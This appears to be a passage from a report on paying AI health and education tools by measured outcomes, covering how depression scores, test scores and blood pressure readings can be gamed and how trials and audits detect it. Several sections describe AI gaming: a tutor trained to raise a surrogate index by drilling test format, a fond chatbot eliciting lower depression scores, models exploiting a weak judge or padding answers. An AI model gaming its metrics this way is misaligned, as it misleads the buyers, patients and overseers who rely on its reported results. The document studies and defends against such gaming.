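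### A depression questionnaire with payment attached

On the PHQ-9, patients report how often in the past two weeks they have had each of nine problems, such as low mood or poor sleep. Each answer scores from 0 to 3, for a total of up to 27. Kroenke, Spitzer and Williams (2001) gave it to 6,000 patients at American clinics, and mental health professionals interviewed 580 of them. Among those interviewed, 88 per cent of the patients with major depression and 12 per cent of those without it scored 10 or more. When the questionnaire was repeated by telephone within two days, the new scores correlated with the first ones at 0.84.

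These results support using the PHQ-9 for screening. If seven of a clinic's 100 patients have major depression, a score of 10 or more will flag about six of them and 11 of the others, so a high score is a reason to look further, not a diagnosis. Löwe and colleagues (2004) found that the score also tracks recovery, but their data came from a research trial, where nobody's income depended on the score.

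In ACCESS, a company's income depends on the patient's depression score. Under CMS's rules, a patient who starts at 10 or more must finish at least five points lower. For a patient who joins because of depression alone, the company gets the first-year rate of $180, rather than $90, only if the starting score is at least 10. As with blood pressure, the company therefore gains if the first score is high and the last one is low.

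A patient can lower their score by five points just by answering "not at all" instead of "several days" to five of the nine questions. A company could encourage this by collecting the final answers straight after a pleasant session, or by having a chatbot the patient has grown fond of ask the questions. The patient might answer sincerely each time, leaving an auditor with little evidence of manipulation. The same score can also mean something different by the end of a study. A course that teaches people to regard tiredness as normal may lower their score for tiredness without making them less tired.

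CMS also requires patients to rate their overall change at the end, and plans to use these ratings to adjust the targets. Any rating counts as a success, so companies have less reason to influence it. But the same patient fills in both forms, so gratitude towards the service could affect both.

### A school test with prizes attached

MAP Growth, the test on which Alpha School bases its claims, selects each question based on the pupil's previous answers. NWEA designed it to show teachers what pupils know and how much they have progressed. Its scores agree closely with state test scores, but most of the evidence for this comes from ordinary schools, where pupils have little to gain from a high score.

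Just before a low-stakes test, Levitt and colleagues (2016) told American pupils that they would receive a reward immediately afterwards if their scores improved. Scores rose by roughly 0.1 to 0.2 SD, although the pupils had no time to learn anything. This was more than the gain from a year of practice in the Khanmigo trial. Offering the same reward in autumn and spring would largely prevent extra effort from being mistaken for growth, and might make both scores more accurate.

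### Protective features and their costs

**An independent test maker** prevents a company from matching the questions to its own lessons, deliberately or not. However, a broad exam may miss a real gain in a narrow skill. A compromise is to have an outside specialist write a narrower test, for example on fractions, from the school curriculum without seeing the product.

**Unseen questions from a large pool** protect against leaks. Suppose pupils normally get half of a 40-question test right, and their software has drilled them on 40 genuine questions. If every pupil's test consists of those 40 questions, scores rise from 50 to 100 per cent. If each test is drawn at random from a pool of 2,000, a pupil will meet 0.8 of the drilled questions on average, and the average score will rise by about one percentage point. But all 2,000 questions have to be written and tried out, and even a large pool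 doesn't protect against software that drills a format all the questions share.

**Testing without the tool** avoids counting the software's answers as the pupil's, which made practice marks misleading in the Turkish experiment by Bastani and colleagues. The equivalent in health is having a nurse measure blood pressure, or having someone outside the company ask about symptoms. This takes staff time and doesn't measure skill in working with AI.

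**A delayed test** excludes what pupils remember only briefly. Some pupils may move away before the test, and those who remain in the two groups may no longer be alike. Other lessons can also help the comparison group catch up, so a real early benefit may be gone by then.

Tests of transfer to new problems show whether pupils have learned more than a procedure. A pupil who has practised 3/4 × 2/3 might be asked how much flour three quarters of a recipe needs. But if the new problem is too remote from the lessons, even excellent teaching will appear to have failed. People outside the company should therefore choose the problems before anyone sees results.

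**Assessors who do not know who had the tool** cannot let their hopes for it affect their ratings. Hróbjartsson and colleagues (2013) examined trials in which some assessors knew which treatment patients had received and others did not. On rating scales, those who knew reported effects about 68 per cent larger on average. With AI, concealment takes extra work, because assessors may guess from a long, tidy note that software helped to write it. Concealment is impossible when patients rate themselves and know what they received.

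**Requiring success on several measures that are hard to raise together** makes lucky or manipulated successes rarer. Suppose a patient who has not improved has a 20 per cent chance of passing each of three measures, and one who has improved has an 80 per cent chance. If the errors are independent, requiring all three cuts the false success rate from 20 to 0.8 per cent, but it also cuts the true success rate from 80 to 51 per cent. The protection depends on the errors being independent. ACCESS requires patients in its mental health track to meet targets for both depression and anxiety, but questionnaires measure both, so a patient who wants to please the company can improve both scores at once.

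Final events, such as survival or finishing a course, leave less room for interpretation but still need careful definition. Counting deaths within 30 days, wherever they occur, removes the incentive to transfer dying patients. Course completion rates, however, can still rise because marking has become more lenient.

Measuring a final event, such as death, also doesn't show what caused it. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality* (Xi, 2026) describes a system that automatically calls an emergency team when software flags a hospital patient as getting worse. Hospital mortality was lower with the system, but an association alone cannot show that the alerts prevented deaths.

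### Rules for a fair trial

Random assignment protects a trial only if nobody can influence who is assigned to each group. Staff who know that the next patient will get the app may save that place for someone keen, so a person outside the company should control the allocation list. In schools, pupils given an AI tutor may share it with classmates in the control group. Assigning whole classes avoids this but requires many more pupils.

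Researchers should then analyse everyone they assigned, which means collecting results from people who stopped using the tool. Suppose an app has no effect, and 200 users and 200 controls would all average 12 on the PHQ-9 at the end. The 60 unhappiest users, who average 16, delete the app and never answer. The remaining 140 average

(200 × 12 − 60 × 16) ÷ 140 = 10.3,

so the app appears to lower scores by 1.7 points. Sending the questionnaire through the app makes this error likely. A separate team that telephones everyone would reduce it, at a higher cost.

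Registering the main outcome and the analysis in advance prevents a company from measuring ten things and choosing the best one afterwards. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) examined large heart trials funded by the US government. Before 2000, 17 of 30 trials reported a significant benefit on their main outcome. After 2000, when researchers had to register outcomes beforehand, 2 of 25 did. Other changes in medicine may explain part of the fall. Researchers can still report unexpected findings under registration, but readers can see that those findings were unplanned.

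Such trials are rare for medical AI. *FDA-cleared AI devices rarely have patient outcome data* (Shroff, 2026) reports that the US regulator had authorised 1,357 devices that use AI or machine learning. Only 34 were linked to registered prospective trials, and three had been evaluated on outcomes such as death, illness or readmission.

Comparing a tool with an active alternative, such as a self-help book, usually shrinks the measured effect, and a trial needs four times as many participants to detect an effect half as large. Based on the effects Firth and colleagues found for depression apps, a trial with an active comparison would need about six times as many people as one with a waiting list. A school choosing between an AI tutor and its current lessons may still reasonably want a trial that compares the two.

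### Short randomised deployments

Clinical prediction tools are hard to evaluate because using one changes the events it predicts. For example, a hospital tool might flag 100 of 1,000 patients as likely to deteriorate. If nobody acted on the flags, 40 of the flagged patients and 20 of the other 900 would deteriorate.

| What clinicians do | Flagged patients who deteriorate | Share of all deteriorating patients whom the tool had flagged |
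|---|---|---|
| Never see the flags | 40 of 100 | 67% |
| Treat flagged patients early | 20 of 100 | 50% |
| Give flagged patients less treatment | 60 of 100 | 75% |

The tool looks most accurate when it does harm. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) analyses when such harm arises, and notes that a decline in accuracy may be a sign of benefit.

Retraining a model on records collected while clinicians were acting on its predictions can make matters worse. Patients like those it flagged often do well in these records because they were treated early, so the new model may stop flagging them. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) shows that repeatedly replacing a model in this way is generally undesirable. More records of the same sort would not help. In *Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction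 models do not reflect an expected reduction*, Schuler, Bhardwaj and Liu (2020) found that without data on what happens when clinicians act on a prediction, an evaluation needs strong assumptions, gives only a best case, or measures nothing meaningful.

*Evaluating Translational AI: A Two-Way Moving Target Problem* proposes short randomised deployments of such tools. In the imaginary hospital, the software could flag patients as usual but randomly choose which flags to show clinicians. The patients with hidden flags would show how accurate the tool is when nobody acts on it, and comparing them with patients whose flags were shown would reveal whether the flags help. If early treatment cuts deterioration from 40 to 20 per cent, about 80 flagged patients in each group would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. That takes 1,600 admissions, so a large hospital could repeat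 the exercise after each major update.

Most tools will have smaller effects. Detecting a fall from 40 to 36 per cent would take about 46,000 admissions, so the trial would need many hospitals or more time. Clinicians may also learn from the flags they see and apply what they learn to all patients, which would hide some of the benefit.

Hiding a flag could harm a patient. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) examines a related practice, in which some patients receive care without a risk score, and argues that updating a model safely requires recent data from such patients. Hiding flags is easiest to defend while nobody knows whether the tool helps. Once there is good evidence that it does, few or no patients should have their flags hidden.

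Where random assignment is impossible, a hospital can compare patients just above and just below the score that triggers treatment. If treatment starts at a predicted risk of 20 per cent, patients at 19 and 21 per cent should be nearly alike in other respects. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact* (2025) adapts this method to models that keep changing and tests it in simulations of a heart-risk tool. The method estimates the effect of treatment only near the threshold, and it fails if staff can adjust a patient's details to raise the score above the threshold.

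### The surrogate index

Some effects take years to appear. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines several short-term measures into a prediction of the long-term outcome. The method needs data from a trial that has recorded only short-term results, and older records that contain both the short-term measures and the long-term outcome, but not the treatment.

Researchers use the older records to learn how the short-term measures S and people's starting characteristics X predict the outcome Y. This prediction, called the surrogate index, is E[Y | S, X], the average outcome among people with the same S and X. Researchers calculate it for everyone in the trial and compare the groups. In the simplest case, they multiply the treatment's effect on each measure by that measure's weight in the prediction and add the results.

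Suppose older records show that each extra SD in arithmetic at age 11 goes with a 10-point higher chance of passing a maths exam at 16, and each extra SD in reasoning adds another 6 points. If the fractions tutor raises arithmetic by 0.2 SD and reasoning by 0.1 SD, its predicted effect on the pass rate is

0.2 × 10 + 0.1 × 6 = 2.6 percentage points.

Athey and colleagues tested the method on a randomised trial of a job programme for welfare recipients in Riverside, California. Over nine years, the programme raised average employment by 6.4 percentage points. They set the long-term results aside and tried to estimate them from early data, using an index built from records at three other Californian sites.

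| Quarters of data used | Effect measured so far | Effect predicted by the index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |

After six quarters, the index was close to the nine-year result, while assuming that the early effect would last gave an estimate nearly twice as large. But researchers needed the long-term data to know that six quarters were enough and three were not. Athey and colleagues suggest building a library of indices that have proved accurate for particular kinds of programme.

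### How optimising the index breaks it

The key assumption is that the whole set of short-term measures meets Prentice's condition for a surrogate. Among people with the same short-term results and starting characteristics, those who had the treatment must have the same long-term prospects as those who did not. Using several measures makes this more plausible, because a programme may work through several skills. The method also assumes that the measures predict the long-term outcome in the trial as they did in the older records.

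Suppose the tutor's developers train it to raise the index, and it learns to drill pupils in the arithmetic test's format, which lifts scores by 0.5 SD without improving arithmetic. The index predicts a gain of 5 percentage points in the pass rate, but the true gain is zero. The assumption no longer holds, because a drilled pupil and an undrilled one can have the same score but different prospects. The weights were accurate for earlier pupils, who had not been drilled in this way.

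Athey and colleagues note that combining several tests can reduce teaching to the test. It cannot eliminate it if a developer can optimise against all of the tests, and an optimiser will favour whichever measure is easiest to raise relative to its weight in the combined score.

Online companies have had the same problem. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. One participant described finding that engagement at seven days predicts engagement at 60 days, and then sending users a notification every seven days. The notifications raise engagement at seven days in a way that stops it predicting engagement at 60.

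Workshop participants also agreed that effects seldom change direction between the short and the long run. In 200 experiments at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95 per cent of the time. However, those experiments mostly used business measures, and two months of viewing is much easier to predict than a child's knowledge years later. The participants still concluded that validating an index requires at least some long experiments.

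### Slow trials and fast models

Developers object that such trials are too slow, expensive and noisy for products that change every few months. The expense is real when effects are small. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of d standard deviations at the usual 5 per cent threshold, a trial with two equal groups needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

people in each. For an effect of 0.05 SD, that is 2 × 7.84 ÷ 0.0025, or about 6,300 pupils per group.

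| Design for detecting 0.05 SD | Pupils per group |
|---|---|
| Assign individual pupils | 6,300 |
| Same, using earlier scores that explain 60% of the variation | 2,500 |
| Assign whole classes of 25, with 10% of the variation between classes | 21,300 |

A small company that had to recruit and test every pupil itself could not reach these numbers. A platform with hundreds of thousands of users could reach them more easily, if schools already give an independent test and the platform can switch a feature on for a random half of users. Sigerson and colleagues report that large platforms run at least 10,000 experiments a year. For such a company, getting data on the right outcome is harder than assigning people at random.

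Noise is also a weaker objection to delayed tests than it seems, because averaging over more pupils reduces it, even when scores vary a lot from pupil to pupil. If drilling has inflated scores by 0.2 SD, however, the average will still be 0.2 SD too high with a million pupils, and the larger sample will make the wrong estimate look more certain.

The strongest of the three objections is that AI changes quickly, so the model tested in a two-year trial may be several generations old by the time the trial ends. *Making rapid evaluation of AI in health care a reality* (Ereira, 2026) describes the Health Foundation's work on faster evaluation in Britain. A quick test is enough for a change that is easy to reverse, such as the wording of a hint, but replacing lessons or clinical staff justifies waiting for a longer trial.

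Some findings also still apply after the model changes, such as the finding that pupils in Tennessee rarely asked Khanmigo for help. A trial can test a subscription, including its updates, instead of one version. Sigerson and colleagues caution that the result then reflects the whole sequence of versions, so it cannot show which update helped. But a school that buys a subscription gets that same sequence. If the company keeps a small random group on the old version after each major update, it can measure what the update added.

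## Audits that detect gaming

A trial shows whether a tool helped the participants, but schools and insurers may keep basing payments on the same measure for years afterwards, so someone has to keep checking it. Most audit methods look for patterns that real improvement would be unlikely to produce. Such a pattern can show that a figure is misleading, but rarely whether anyone intended it to mislead.

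### Comparing two tests

An audit test is a second, low-stakes measure of the same outcome. The auditor needs results on both tests from at least two years, for the same pupils or for similar groups. Suppose pupils using the fractions tutor gain 0.40 SD on the state exam, which determines the company's fee, but 0.10 SD on an audit test that carries no reward. The share of the gain that does not carry over is

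1 − (0.10 ÷ 0.40) = 75 per cent.

This comparison exposed score inflation in Texas. But the 75 per cent may not all be inflation, because the two tests may cover different material, and pupils may not try hard on a test that doesn't count. Low effort has little effect on the comparison of gains if it stays the same every year, but a change in effort would distort the comparison. *Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems* (Koretz and Béguin, 2010) adds that the tests may exclude different pupils or use different samples of schools. Often there is no suitable audit test. The American national test, for example, covers only three grades and is not given every year.

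Auditors also have to decide how large a gap between the tests to tolerate. When the US began judging schools by their state test results under federal law, an official panel concluded that any growth on the national test should be enough to confirm growth on a state test, partly because the tests differ in format. Under that rule, a gain of 0.10 SD on the national test would confirm a gain of 0.40 SD on a state test. Koretz and Béguin object that format is usually irrelevant to what a test is supposed to measure. If pupils can add fractions only in the state exam's format, the gap is a sign that state scores are inflated.

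### Audit questions inside the exam

Koretz and Béguin propose building the audit into the exam. Some audit questions would cover parts of the curriculum that the exam usually omits. Others would test familiar content in an unfamiliar style. For example, if an algebra exam always shows lines that slope upwards, an audit question could show one that slopes downwards. Pupils would answer the audit questions and the usual ones in the same sitting, so differences in effort would be less of a problem.

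Suppose pupils at two schools used to get 60 per cent of the ordinary questions right and 58 per cent of the audit questions. Three years later, the results are:

| School | Ordinary questions | Audit questions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75% | 72% | 3 points |
| B | 75% | 61% | 14 points |

The schools have the same official result, but most of School B's gain is limited to the usual questions.

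Deciding when to add audit questions is difficult. Exam boards repeat some questions from year to year and treat better answers to them as real improvement. If teachers have coached pupils on those questions, the whole scale drifts upwards. Audit questions included from the first year avoid this problem, because the board can put them on the same scale before any coaching begins. But the board must then write them before anyone knows which shortcuts teachers will find, and teachers have years to notice them.

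Audit questions added later can target shortcuts that already appear in test-preparation books. They may miss score inflation from before they were added, but they can still show which schools have unusually large gaps. Koretz and Béguin also suggest preparing several sets of audit questions at the start and rotating them. In the first trials, which used maths tests in three grades, the audit questions often worked as intended.

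### Too many results just past a threshold

When a reward depends on a threshold, people may push results over it, leaving too few just below and too many just above, a pattern economists call bunching. To measure it, an auditor needs every individual result and a range of scores that someone could plausibly have changed. The auditor fits a smooth curve to the results outside that range and uses it to estimate how many should fall inside.

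Suppose the pass mark is 65 and the curve predicts 1,000 exams at each score from 60 to 65. The auditor finds only 600 at each score from 60 to 64, but 3,000 at 65. There are 2,000 fewer exams than predicted just below the pass mark and 2,000 more at it. This suggests that markers raised 40 per cent of the 5,000 exams that would have narrowly failed.

In *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, Dee, Dobbie and colleagues applied this method to New York's Regents exams, which pupils need to pass to finish high school. Teachers at the pupils' own schools marked the exams. The researchers estimate that teachers inflated about 6 per cent of all scores and 44 per cent of those close to a pass mark in 1.6 million exams taken in New York City between 2004 and 2010.

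They also tested innocent explanations. Pupils could hardly have aimed for exactly 65, because only the markers had the charts that converted points into final scores. State rules required schools to re-mark maths and science exams that scored from 60 to 64, but correcting honest mistakes should have lowered some scores as well as raised others. Tests for younger pupils, which the state marked centrally, showed no bunching. The strongest evidence is that score inflation fell by about 80 per cent in 2011, when the state told schools to stop re-marking near misses, and disappeared in 2012, when teachers from other schools took over the marking.

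Teachers inflated the scores deliberately, but pressure on schools does not seem to have been the main cause. Inflation was more common before New York began judging schools by these exams, and a bonus scheme for teachers did not increase it. Dee and colleagues think many teachers wanted to spare pupils the consequences of failing. An inflated score raised a pupil's chance of graduating by about 17 percentage points. But it lowered the chance of meeting the requirements for an advanced diploma by about 10 points, probably because some pupils moved on without learning the basics.

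### Blood pressure readings near a threshold

Bunching doesn't always mean that someone has falsified a record. *Examining organisational responses to performance-based financial incentive systems* found a threshold effect in flu vaccination rates among National Health Service staff that shifted when the target changed. This is good evidence that the target influenced behaviour, but an organisation can reach a vaccination target by vaccinating more people. The paper also cites research that found bunching just before the four-hour limit for waits in English emergency departments, though some of those patients may really have left sooner.

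Several studies have looked for bunching in blood pressure readings, mostly at thresholds that trigger an alert or referral rather than a payment. *Are self-reported telemonitored blood pressure readings affected by end-digit preference* (Parker, Paterson and colleagues, 2018) examined a Scottish service in which patients measured their blood pressure at home and texted in the result. For most patients, a reading of 135/85 or more set off an alert. The study compared 44,150 texted readings with 20,705 from an earlier trial in which the device sent each reading automatically.

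The most common upper reading in the texts was 134, just below the alert level. It made up 3.7 per cent of texted readings and 2.8 per cent of automatic ones. Patients in the earlier trial had higher blood pressure, so the researchers repeated the comparison among patients whose typical readings were similar. A reading of 134 still had about 1.5 times as high odds in the texts as in the automatic readings. Some patients apparently adjusted their readings, but too few to matter much for their treatment.

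Spikes can also have causes other than gaming. *Terminal Digit Preference and Threshold Avoidance in Digital Blood Pressure Measurements* (von Dadelszen, Sandhu and colleagues, 2026) examined readings that health workers in Africa and South Asia had copied from digital devices. In one set of trials, an upper reading of 140 required a referral. There were signs of avoidance around thresholds in those trials, but also in a second project that had no such rule. About 14 per cent of all values ended in zero, compared with an expected 10 per cent. An error in the devices' calculations caused 6.6 per cent of lower readings to be exactly 62.

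Sometimes the reporting rules themselves produce favourable readings. Healthmonix's *Controlling High Blood Pressure* describes a 2026 American quality measure under which a clinic reports the lowest systolic and lowest diastolic values when a patient has several readings on one day. A patient who measures 138/92 and then 144/88 therefore counts as 138/88, which is below the usual target of 140/90 even though neither reading was. An auditor would find too many values under the target at clinics that had followed the rules exactly.

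In ACCESS, a company can choose which of the cuff's readings to submit. An auditor with the full device logs could test directly whether the company chose favourable ones. If each of 200 patients has ten sets of readings and the company picks one without regard to the result, it should submit the lowest set for about 20 patients. If it submitted the lowest set for 120, chance could not explain the difference. The cause could still be drift, if the software stops asking for readings once a patient reaches the target.

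### Suspicious answers in Chicago

In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt looked for cheating by teachers and administrators in Chicago's elementary schools. Such cheating can include changing pupils' answer sheets, according to Chicago Booth's *The Cheating Curve*. Their method combines two indicators and needs each pupil's answer to every question and their scores over several years.

Two indicators can suggest that a teacher changed pupils' test answers. The first is an unexpected jump in a class's scores, followed by unusually small gains or a fall the next year, because the pupils had learned nothing extra. The second is a suspicious pattern of answers, such as many pupils in a class giving the same answers to a block of questions.

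Each indicator can occur innocently. An excellent teacher can produce a large jump, and pupils who learned the same wrong method may make the same mistakes. They are less likely to occur together by chance. Suppose 50 of 1,000 classes have a teacher who cheats, and each indicator flags 80 per cent of those classes and 5 per cent of the honest ones. If the indicators are independent within each group, the results are:

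| Rule | Cheating classes flagged | Honest classes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One indicator | 40 | 48 |
| Both indicators | 32 | 2 |

Requiring both misses a few more cheating classes but prevents nearly all the false accusations.

Jacob and Levitt estimate that serious cheating occurred in at least 4 to 5 per cent of classrooms a year. Cheating seemed to respond strongly to fairly small changes in incentives, unlike the inflation of Regents scores. The school district later retested selected classes under supervision. Scores fell sharply in the classes the method had flagged, while classes with large gains but normal answer patterns mostly kept their gains.

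### When random checks deter cheating

An auditor can also measure a random sample of people again, for example by sending a nurse to take their blood pressure. To deter gaming, the expected penalty has to outweigh the expected gain. Let G be what a company gains from one false success, p the chance that an audit catches it, and F the penalty on top of repaying G. Cheating loses money on average if

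(1 − p)G − pF < 0, or F > G(1 − p) ÷ p.

Take G as $144, the payment that ACCESS withholds for each patient until the end of the year. If auditors check 2 per cent of cases and always recognise a false one, the penalty must exceed

$144 × 0.98 ÷ 0.02 = $7,056 per case.

If the company had to repay only the $144, it would still expect to make $141 from each false success. If auditors recognised only half of the false cases they checked, the penalty would have to exceed $14,256.

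An extra success in ACCESS can be worth as much as $576. At that value and a 2 per cent audit rate, the penalty would have to exceed $28,224 to deter gaming.

An extrapolated penalty applies the error rate in an audit sample to all of a company's cases. The regulator then doesn't need to fine the company thousands of dollars over one blood pressure reading, which few regulators would do. Suppose 300 of a company's 1,000 patients are false successes worth $144 each, for a total of $43,200. An audit of 20 patients would find about six false successes. Repaying those six would cost the company $864, but extrapolating the 30 per cent error rate to all 1,000 patients would recover the full $43,200.

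If auditors check every company this way, a penalty slightly larger than the false gain makes cheating unprofitable. If they check one company in five, the total bill must be more than five times the false gain. Extrapolation also magnifies sampling error. With only 20 patients, the margin of error on the 30 per cent is about 20 percentage points either way, so the estimated false gain could be anywhere from $14,400 to $72,000. Auditors can check more patients, or charge only the lower end of the range.

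A repeat blood pressure reading can differ from the company's for innocent reasons. The patient's blood pressure may have changed since the first reading, and many people have higher readings when a nurse is present. The auditor therefore needs to know how much repeat readings usually differ when no money is at stake. Random checks can also find unintentional drift, though penalties do not deter it.

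### Auditing an AI product

**Log tests** look for use that rises without learning. An auditor might find that pupils' weekly minutes rose by 30 per cent over a year while the number of skills they mastered stayed flat. Harder topics or an influx of new pupils could explain this, so the auditor should compare pupils at the same stage of the course. Conversations can also be scored. Kobler and colleagues measure how often students resist guidance:

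resistance = (demands for the answer + 0.5 × hints ignored) ÷ hints given.

A student who receives ten hints, demands the answer after four of them and ignores two others gets a score of 0.5. The researchers chose the weight of 0.5 from their own teaching experience.

With **hidden test cases**, the auditor keeps a set of questions private and checks whether a new version of the product improves as much on them as on the public ones. The auditor compares gains rather than scores because the private questions may be harder. Zhang and colleagues (2024) wrote new school maths problems to match a well-known public set and found that several models did noticeably worse on the new ones, while the strongest models showed little difference.

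**A second judge** should differ from the one used in training, so that it is less likely to make the same mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues, for example, used a panel of models to calculate an exploitation rate, a cautious measure because it counts only unanimous rejections. In science questions, the rate rose from 63 to 75 per cent under the weak judge. Disagreement alone does not prove gaming, since the second judge may be wrong.

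**Evaluator stress tests** change answers in known ways and check whether the evaluator's scores change as they should. Padding or harmless rewording should not raise the score, while deleting vital advice or inserting a wrong dose should lower it sharply. The same method can test a claimed improvement. Suppose a new version of a health assistant scores ten points above the old one, but only three points above it after an editor removes padding from both versions' answers. Seven of the ten points then came from padding, provided the editor removed nothing useful.

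**Comparing versions** of a product from before and after a metric became a target can show whether the target changed the product. The auditor runs both versions on the same hidden cases and checks whether the targeted measure improved more than other measures. If the old version is unavailable, the auditor must rely on past records, which are easier to misread. For example, *Association of an Automated Blood Pressure Measurement Quality Improvement Program* describes 11 clinics that switched to automated monitors. Average upper readings immediately rose by 5 points and 14.5 per cent fewer readings fell below 140/90, although patients' health had not suddenly changed.

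Computer scientists have also tried to detect reward hacking automatically. *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) describes six detectors, tested mainly on video games and simulated robots. One raises an alarm when the correlation between the training reward and the true objective falls by more than 0.5. The detectors found 81.7 per cent of the cases that experts had identified, and 78.4 per cent of their alarms were correct. But the researchers could measure the true objective continuously, whereas the developer of an AI tutor may have to wait months to find out what pupils have learned.

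Most of these methods have had little testing on real products:

| Method | Use on deployed education or health tools | Use in the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Log tests | Chatbots in university courses | Simulated tutors |
| Hidden test cases | No published audit apparent | General models on school maths |
| Second judge | Physicians and GPT-4.1 rating notes at Penda's clinics | Models trained on medical rubrics |
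| Evaluator stress tests | No published audit apparent | Medical rubrics and benchmarks |
| Automated detectors | No published audit apparent | Games and simulations |
| Versions before and after a target | No published audit of an AI product apparent | Models before and after training on a reward |

### False accusations

A detector that works well in the laboratory can produce mostly false alarms where gaming is rare. If reward hacking occurred in 20 per cent of the cases used to test Shihab and colleagues' detectors, their results would imply that the detectors wrongly flagged about 6 per cent of the clean cases. With the same error rates, about three quarters of the alarms would be false if only 2 per cent of real products had the problem.

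Testing many companies creates a similar risk. If an auditor checks 160 honest companies with a threshold that wrongly flags one in 20, about eight will look suspicious. A flag should therefore lead to a second check with different data, as in Chicago, before anyone loses money or a job.

It is also easier to detect a pattern of gaming with statistics than to identify who was responsible. Dee and colleagues could estimate how many Regents scores teachers had inflated but couldn't tell which ones, because a pupil who scored exactly 65 may well have earned it. To prove gaming, an investigator usually needs evidence of what people knew, such as messages in which staff discuss a reading they chose to leave out.

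### Access to the data

Auditors often lack the records they need. Dee and colleagues had no scores for individual questions and could not tell who had marked each exam. With that information, they could have checked whether particular teachers gave extra marks for essays only when a pupil was close to passing.

An AI company holds even more of the evidence. An outsider auditing the blood pressure app would need the readings the company did not submit as well as those it did. Auditing the tutor would require the conversations, the date of each update and the old versions. Checking for reward hacking during training requires saved copies of the model and the judge's scores, which companies seldom share. Mahmoud and colleagues' warning signal does not require a panel, but it does require the probabilities the model assigns to its own words.

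A buyer should use the original contract to require the company to keep these records, because nobody can audit deleted logs. The auditor should choose the sample, since the company could otherwise select its best cases. Pupils' conversations and patients' readings are private, so the auditor may have to run the tests on the company's computers and take away only the totals. This protects users but makes missing records harder to spot.

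### When people learn how the audit works

People who know how an audit works can change their behaviour to avoid detection. A company that expects a bunching test could report values of 124 or 127 instead of 129. Bunching tests also miss manipulation that affects everyone equally. For example, if markers add five points to every exam, the curve stays smooth. Paying for each point of improvement, with no threshold, would remove the reason to bunch, but it would also remove the gap that auditors use to detect gaming.

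Audit questions also lose their value once teachers recognise them. Koretz and Béguin's rotating sets would help, as would giving new questions to only a sample of pupils, so that most teachers don't see them. For AI products, the auditor can write new hidden cases for each audit and change judges from time to time. A developer who can submit many versions and see each score may learn to pass even a hidden test, so auditors should limit attempts or report only pass or fail.

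Auditors can still publish the general rules, such as the chance of an audit and the size of the penalty, because companies need to know these for the penalty to deter them. Only the particular questions, patients and dates have to stay secret until the audit is over.
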